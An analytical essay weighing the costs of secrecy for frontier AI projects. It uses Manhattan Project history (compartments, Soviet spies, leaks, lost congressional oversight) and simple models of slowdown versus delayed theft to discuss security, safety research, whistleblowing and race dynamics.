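Secrecy works best against adversaries who can't discover an idea themselves and won't go to much trouble to steal it. The grades in the table are typical.

| Adversary | What secrecy can achieve | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs and small groups that rely on published work (OC1 to OC2) | Deny them methods, code or weights that they couldn't produce themselves | Protect an exposed server from automated scans |
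| Criminal gangs (OC3) | Make the project less likely to be a chosen target | Stop attacks on whoever is exposed |
| Rival companies (up to OC3) | Delay imitation, and hide when the next model will be ready | Prevent independent discovery, or distillation of a model on sale |
| Insiders (OC3) | Limit each person to one part of the project's knowledge | Hide an insight from people who need it, or make them forget it when they leave |
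| A state that hasn't noticed the project (OC4 to OC5) | Keep the project off its list of targets for a time | Warn the project when that time is over |
| A state that is already looking (OC4 to OC5) | Force it to attack each compartment separately, and make its operations harder to plan | Replace vetted staff, isolated networks and the other measures of SL4 and SL5 |
| The project's own government | Keep early work out of official attention | Protect anything that the government can legally demand |

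## Weighing what secrecy costs

People who argue for a secret AI project often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Official histories record how its secrecy worked, whom it failed to keep out, and what harm the scientists thought it did.

### How the Manhattan Project kept its secrets

The US Army took over the project in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, employees could have only the classified information they needed for their jobs. They worked in small teams that couldn't discuss each other's work. Managers divided up factory blueprints and split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Most workers didn't know what their plant made, and officials at one uranium plant gave them a plausible but false explanation.

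Scientists at different sites needed permission to exchange results. In June 1943 Groves met J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and Arthur Compton, who ran the laboratory in Chicago. They agreed on what the two laboratories could share and named the people who could share it. The laboratories could not share production schedules. Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago to discuss the most sensitive questions.

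The rules were looser inside Los Alamos. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* says that people could read any document that would help them work better, and that nobody regulated conversation. Scientists discussed technical problems at a weekly colloquium. Groves complained that it revealed too much about the whole project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians.

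This freedom depended on strict limits on contact with the outside world. The Army censored residents' letters, listened to some long-distance calls and restricted travel. An AI company that adopted the colloquium but let everyone go home in the evening would be copying the freedom without those limits.

### How Soviet agents got in anyway

The secrecy worked against Germany and Japan. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* reports that both heard rumours but neither got a spy inside. The Soviet Union did much better. Its intelligence service learned in September 1941 of British and American talk about a bomb, almost a year before the Army set up its part of the project.

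At least four people at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, passed on detailed weapon designs. Theodore Hall, another physicist, gave information about implosion, which uses explosives to compress the bomb's core. The third was David Greenglass, an Army machinist. Historians confirmed the fourth, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019 (Carr and McGehee, 2021, *The fourth atomic spy*). Most of the project's spies sympathised with communism and volunteered to spy, and Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass didn't know about one another.

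The relaxed rules at Los Alamos don't fully explain Soviet atomic espionage. Greenglass stole information even though the colloquium excluded technicians like him, and Soviet agents also found sources at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories. Stricter compartments might have reduced what each spy could take, but they couldn't have kept the design from the people working on it. Fuchs, for example, worked in the Theoretical Division and needed to know a good deal about the design to do his job.

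Careless talk was a much more common problem than spying in the Manhattan Project. There were more than 1,500 leak investigations (Federation of American Scientists, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, 2014), while the National Counterintelligence Center counts about a hundred instances of espionage. At Los Alamos, night patrols confiscated about 30 documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock up.

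Groves also chose speed over caution in hiring. Security officers suspected Oppenheimer because of his past communist associations, and one suggested replacing him. Groves ordered his clearance anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". That decision worked out well, but it shows how hard it is for a project in a hurry to turn away talented people.

### What the spies saved and what the rules cost

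The Department of Energy estimates that spying helped the Soviet Union test its first bomb, in August 1949, at least 12 to 18 months sooner than it otherwise would have. The historian David Holloway thought the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without any stolen information, which implies that spying saved two to three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, questions whether spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously. But he accepts that the data made them more confident of success.

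An interviewee in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies* says that the Soviets avoided all the dead ends the Americans had pursued. That is a good reason to think spying saved them time, since checking a design that works is usually easier than finding one. A saving of one to three years seems plausible, though nobody can know how long the Soviet bomb would have taken without the spies.

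The rules may have delayed the Americans by a similar amount. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had stopped scientists from realising they could produce enough uranium-235 for a bomb. Without the rules, he said, "We could have had it eighteen months earlier." That estimate is probably too high, because Szilard had disliked the rules throughout and the bomb depended on enormous factories that took years to build.

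Other scientists thought secrecy had real drawbacks. Edward Condon concluded after a month at Los Alamos that he would be more useful back at Westinghouse, partly because the security policy depressed him. James Franck conceded in September 1945 that the Army had needed to be unrelenting, but said the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

Groves believed the opposite, that compartments made people more efficient by keeping them to their own tasks. He may have been right about factory workers, who could do their jobs without knowing what the factory made. The argument is weaker for researchers, who often can't tell in advance whose results they will need.

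### What carries over to AI

AI companies resemble the Manhattan Project in needing scarce experts, many of them from abroad, and in holding ideas that one person can carry out in their head. Several differences make secrecy harder for them:

- **Powers.** The Army drafted some suspected scientists and posted them away from sensitive work. The government also asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy. A company can dismiss a suspect, who may then join a competitor.
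- **Motives.** Atomic spies risked long prison sentences or execution, so few did it just for money. Someone who takes a company's secrets usually risks less and may get a better-paid job.
- **Copying.** Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material during the project. As plain text, that is roughly 30 megabytes, which a connection of 1 gigabit per second can send in a quarter of a second.
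- **Use.** The Soviet Union had the bomb design but still had to produce plutonium. A thief with model weights and suitable computers can run the model immediately.

Stolen algorithmic insights resemble the stolen bomb design more than stolen weights do, because the thief still needs chips, data and engineers. The Soviet case is therefore a better guide to the theft of insights than of weights. But the estimate of one to three years may not apply to AI, because rival companies often discover the same method within months.

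### Slower research

Security slows researchers partly by making them wait. Suppose an experiment takes three days and approval for the next one takes another day. A researcher who works on one question at a time will finish 25% fewer experiments. Someone with several projects can work on another while waiting, so the loss is greatest in exploratory research, where each result determines what to try next.

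While OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, relaying a Financial Times report, says some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with. One complained, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI later refined the system. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* also reports that the restrictions frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Neither report measures the slowdown, and frustrated employees may overestimate it.

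Compartments also hide duplicated work and useful connections between teams. In December 1942, Compton suggested partly remedying this by letting more "responsible persons" see work in other compartments. An AI laboratory could similarly let a few senior researchers see enough of each team's work to tell two teams when they are working on the same problem. These researchers would need the closest protection from spies.

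### Whether safety research suffers most

Some AI safety researchers expect strict security to slow their work more than it slows the development of better models. Much safety research involves experiments on the newest model, such as provoking it to misbehave or testing whether another system can detect the misbehavior. These experiments require giving many people and programs access to the model, which strict security limits. By contrast, a team developing a new training method can often test it on a small model first.

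Security rules are especially likely to hamper interpretability research, because the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues places it inside the weight enclaves, where all the restrictions on code apply. Researchers may also be unable to take large amounts of data out, because measurements of a model's internals can reveal information about its weights.

Safety research falls further behind model development when security slows it more. Suppose security slows model development by 10% and safety research by 30%. When the next model is ready, the safety team will have done about 78% (0.7 ÷ 0.9) of the work it would have finished by that stage without the security measures. A laboratory can reduce this gap by giving safety researchers priority for approvals and for computers inside the isolated area.

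The argument is weaker for safety research on small or public models, since strict security hardly affects that work. An unprotected laboratory would also not necessarily be better for safety, because a thief who took the model could remove the safeguards the safety team had built.

Keeping safety results secret is harder to justify than restricting access to the model. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that unpublished work leads teams to duplicate each other's efforts, and that other laboratories may build more capable models without the unpublished safety techniques. It suggests that most of this work stays unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time, but warns that companies may also hold back important results for commercial gain. Some safety methods also make models more useful, so a company needs to check for this effect before it publishes. Keeping a method without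 this effect secret protects little and can leave other companies' models less safe.

### Does secrecy corrode an organisation?

In *The Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz (1989), an engineering professor at Dartmouth, argues that secrecy can work well in an emergency but weakens an organisation that keeps it up. The title comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who called openness the best weapon of a democracy. His argument is about peacetime technology development, and he accepts that some secrets, such as the positions of submarines, are justified.

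The argument depends on a distinction between ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, and "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep, perhaps because their reputations or budgets depend on them. In open science, critics can attack a cherished error in journals and at meetings. In a secret project, they can appeal only to their superiors, so the side with more political strength tends to win, whatever the evidence.

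Secrecy also makes it safer to hide waste and failure. As employees see colleagues get away with this, more of them do it. But the practice spreads slowly, which is how Kantrowitz explains the success of secret wartime projects. They recruited people from open universities and companies who still had the habits of open science, and the war ended before those habits wore off.

There are good replies to this argument. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and many defence contractors have done secret technical work for decades without obviously failing. The NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important method of breaking codes, years before academic researchers published it. Many private companies also develop products successfully in secret. Kantrowitz offers few examples, and admits that researchers like himself start with a strong bias towards openness.

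These replies show that secrecy doesn't always ruin an organisation, but it could still do harm. We can't know how well the NSA would have done with more outside criticism, and a secret body can hide its failures more easily than its successes. Customers eventually try a company's product and complain, which is a check that secret government projects lack. An AI company loses some of that check if it keeps its best models for internal use.

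How long a project should stay secret depends on whether secrecy slows it more each year. If the project loses 5% of a year's progress every year, it will have lost 3.6 months after six years. If the loss starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points a year, the six-year total is 12.6 months. The two cases differ little after two years (1.2 months lost versus 1.8), so a small early loss is poor evidence that secrecy will remain tolerable.

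One of Kantrowitz's proposals would let a secret project still get some outside criticism. He wanted the government to fund small, open research programmes, with no access to secrets, on the science behind the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence plan of the 1980s. An AI project could similarly pay university teams to look for flaws in its general approach, using public models. The teams would miss problems specific to the secret model, but the project's managers couldn't easily silence them.

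### Less oversight and fewer warnings

Officials kept the Manhattan Project secret from American politicians as well as from enemies. In February 1944 they expected to need at least $600 million for the following year, so they briefed three House leaders, and in June four senators. Most other members of Congress approved the money without knowing its purpose. When Congressman Albert Engel demanded details of rumoured waste, officials persuaded him to drop his objections by promising him a visit. He and four colleagues spent two days at the Tennessee plant in May 1945 and came away satisfied, but one of their guides was Groves, who ran the project.

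The historian Alex Wellerstein judges that the Manhattan Project's secrecy succeeded against the Axis powers and the American public but failed against the Soviet Union. An AI project could easily end up in the same position, because voters and legislators usually can't spy on it and are therefore much easier to keep uninformed than a foreign intelligence service. A project that can't stop a leading state from learning certain facts should be especially reluctant to hide them from its own country's legislators.

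Outsiders already know little about how far AI companies have automated their own research. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. More secrecy would make a sudden acceleration even harder to notice.

Automation could also reduce the number of people able to raise an alarm. If each employee who knows about a serious danger has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, at least one person in a project with 1,000 such employees will almost certainly report it. In a project with 20 people directing AI agents, the chance is only 18%. The company can monitor those agents continuously and erase their memories. It would still struggle to hide its data centres, and investors would want some evidence of progress, so complete secrecy seems unlikely. But outsiders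 could know that a project exists without knowing what its newest model can do.

A whistleblower also has to be believed, and a public claim that a company's AI has become dangerously capable sounds much like the industry's advertising. Internal documents could prove the claim, but taking them would break the same rules that stop thieves. A project can spare employees the choice between being doubted and breaking those rules by giving them a protected way to contact an outside inspector who is allowed to see the evidence.

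Kantrowitz points out that a 1982 American order on secrecy prohibited officials from classifying information to hide crimes or inefficiency, or to avoid embarrassment. He reads the list as a guide to how people abuse secrecy. Someone outside the organisation needs to enforce a ban like this, since the people best placed to notice a violation may be the ones committing it.

### Suspicion by nationality

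Manhattan Project investigators paid extra attention to scientists who had recently come from abroad, particularly from countries under Axis control. This would have singled out Fuchs, who was born in Germany, but also Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who became one of the project's scientific leaders. It would have missed Hall, Greenglass and Seborer, all born in New York City. Political belief was a much better clue than birthplace, though many of the project's loyal scientists had left-wing views too.

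Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 employees, 400 of them from a rival country. Assume that 0.5% of this group are spies, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. Dismissing all 400 would remove two spies on average, along with 398 honest people. The rival could then try to recruit among the 600 who remained.

Some of the people a project rejects will work for its rivals. In the 1950s the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, after unproven allegations, and he later led work on China's missiles. AI companies could repeat this mistake on a larger scale, since so many top AI researchers come from China. Checking everyone who can reach the most sensitive assets is slower but fairer than excluding people by birthplace, and it would have had some chance of catching all four Los Alamos spies.

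### Rivals who assume the worst

A country that can't see its rival's progress may assume that the rival is ahead. In early 1944, Allied intelligence suggested that Germany might have reached an advanced stage in building a bomb, when its programme was in fact far behind. Fear of a German bomb gave the Americans a reason to hurry. Two countries that hide their progress from each other can create the same fear on both sides, and a developer that believes it is losing has a strong incentive to skip safety tests.

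More information doesn't always make a race safer, however. In a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, danger is greatest when the competitors are hostile, know how the others are doing, and have only small leads. A team that learns its rival is one month behind may cut corners to stay in front. In a later model by Eoghan Stafford and others, a very uneven race is worse in some circumstances, because the team far behind sees no way to win without taking risks. Which model fits depends on facts about the competitors that are hard to know in advance.

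Discovering a spy can also make cooperation harder. The 1946 exposure of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, may have reduced the chance of international control of nuclear weapons. Better security could therefore help relations between rivals if it prevents thefts that would otherwise cause a crisis.

Countries can keep their methods secret and still reveal something about their progress. For example, two governments could let a trusted third party test their most capable models and report whether either had passed an agreed danger threshold. Each would still have to trust that the other wasn't hiding a better model, which is the hardest part of any such agreement. Disclosure is most useful when both sides are overestimating each other, as the Allies overestimated Germany's atomic bomb program.

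### Comparing the slowdown with the delay

A project can compare the main cost of secrecy with its main benefit by putting both in months:

change in lead = months by which secrecy delays the rival − (slowdown × months the secrecy lasts)

If secrecy slows a project by 20% for two years, the project loses 4.8 months of progress (0.2 × 24). Secrecy then increases the project's lead only if it delays the rival by more than 4.8 months. An eight-month delay would add about three months to the lead, but a two-month delay would leave the project with a smaller lead than it would have had without secrecy.

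Secrecy delays a rival mainly by making theft less likely. The expected delay is the reduction in the chance of theft multiplied by the time a theft would save the rival. The table shows how many percentage points secrecy must cut from the two-year chance of theft to break even.

| Slowdown | Progress lost in two years | If a theft saves 6 months | If it saves 12 months | If it saves 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
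| 5% | 1.2 months | 20 points | 10 points | 7 points |
| 10% | 2.4 months | 40 points | 20 points | 13 points |
| 20% | 4.8 months | 80 points | 40 points | 27 points |
| 30% | 7.2 months | Can't break even | 60 points | 40 points |

At the lower end of the Department of Energy's estimate for the Soviet bomb, a theft saves an adversary 12 months. Security measures that slow the project by 20% are then worthwhile only if they cut the chance of theft by more than 40 percentage points, for example from 60% to below 20%. Few measures could do that against a leading intelligence service. Measures that slow the project by 5% need to cut the chance only from 60% to below 50%, which is much more realistic.

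Secrecy is harder to justify when several projects hold the same insight. Suppose three companies have it and each has an independent 50% chance of having it stolen. The rival then has an 87.5% chance of getting it from at least one of them. If one company cuts its own risk to 10%, the rival's chance falls by only ten points, to 77.5%. If stealing the insight would save the rival 12 months, that company's effort adds an expected delay of 1.2 months. The companies would gain much more by all improving their security together.

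Independent discovery also limits the benefit of secrecy. If the rival would find an insight by itself in three months, hiding it can't delay the rival for longer than that. If secrecy slows the project by 20%, the project loses three months of progress over 15 months, which cancels the gain. Secrecy therefore remains worthwhile only if it keeps protecting new insights.

A project can improve the balance between security and speed by applying the strictest rules to fewer people. If only a tenth of the staff work 20% more slowly and nobody else has to wait for them, the overall slowdown is about 2%, or half a month over two years. Limiting the rules to a small group is easier when protecting weights than when protecting insights.

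Lead time isn't every project's main concern. A laboratory whose model could help criminals make weapons may accept losing several months to keep the weights from spreading, even if it falls behind a competitor. A laboratory that is already behind has little the leader would want to steal, so secrecy may slow it down for almost no benefit.

Distrust between countries and lost oversight can't be measured in months, so a project has to judge them separately. For each secrecy rule, it can name an outsider who will still see what the rule hides and an employee who can safely complain about the rule. It can also give each rule an end date, so that its supporters have to argue for it again after the first emergency has passed.
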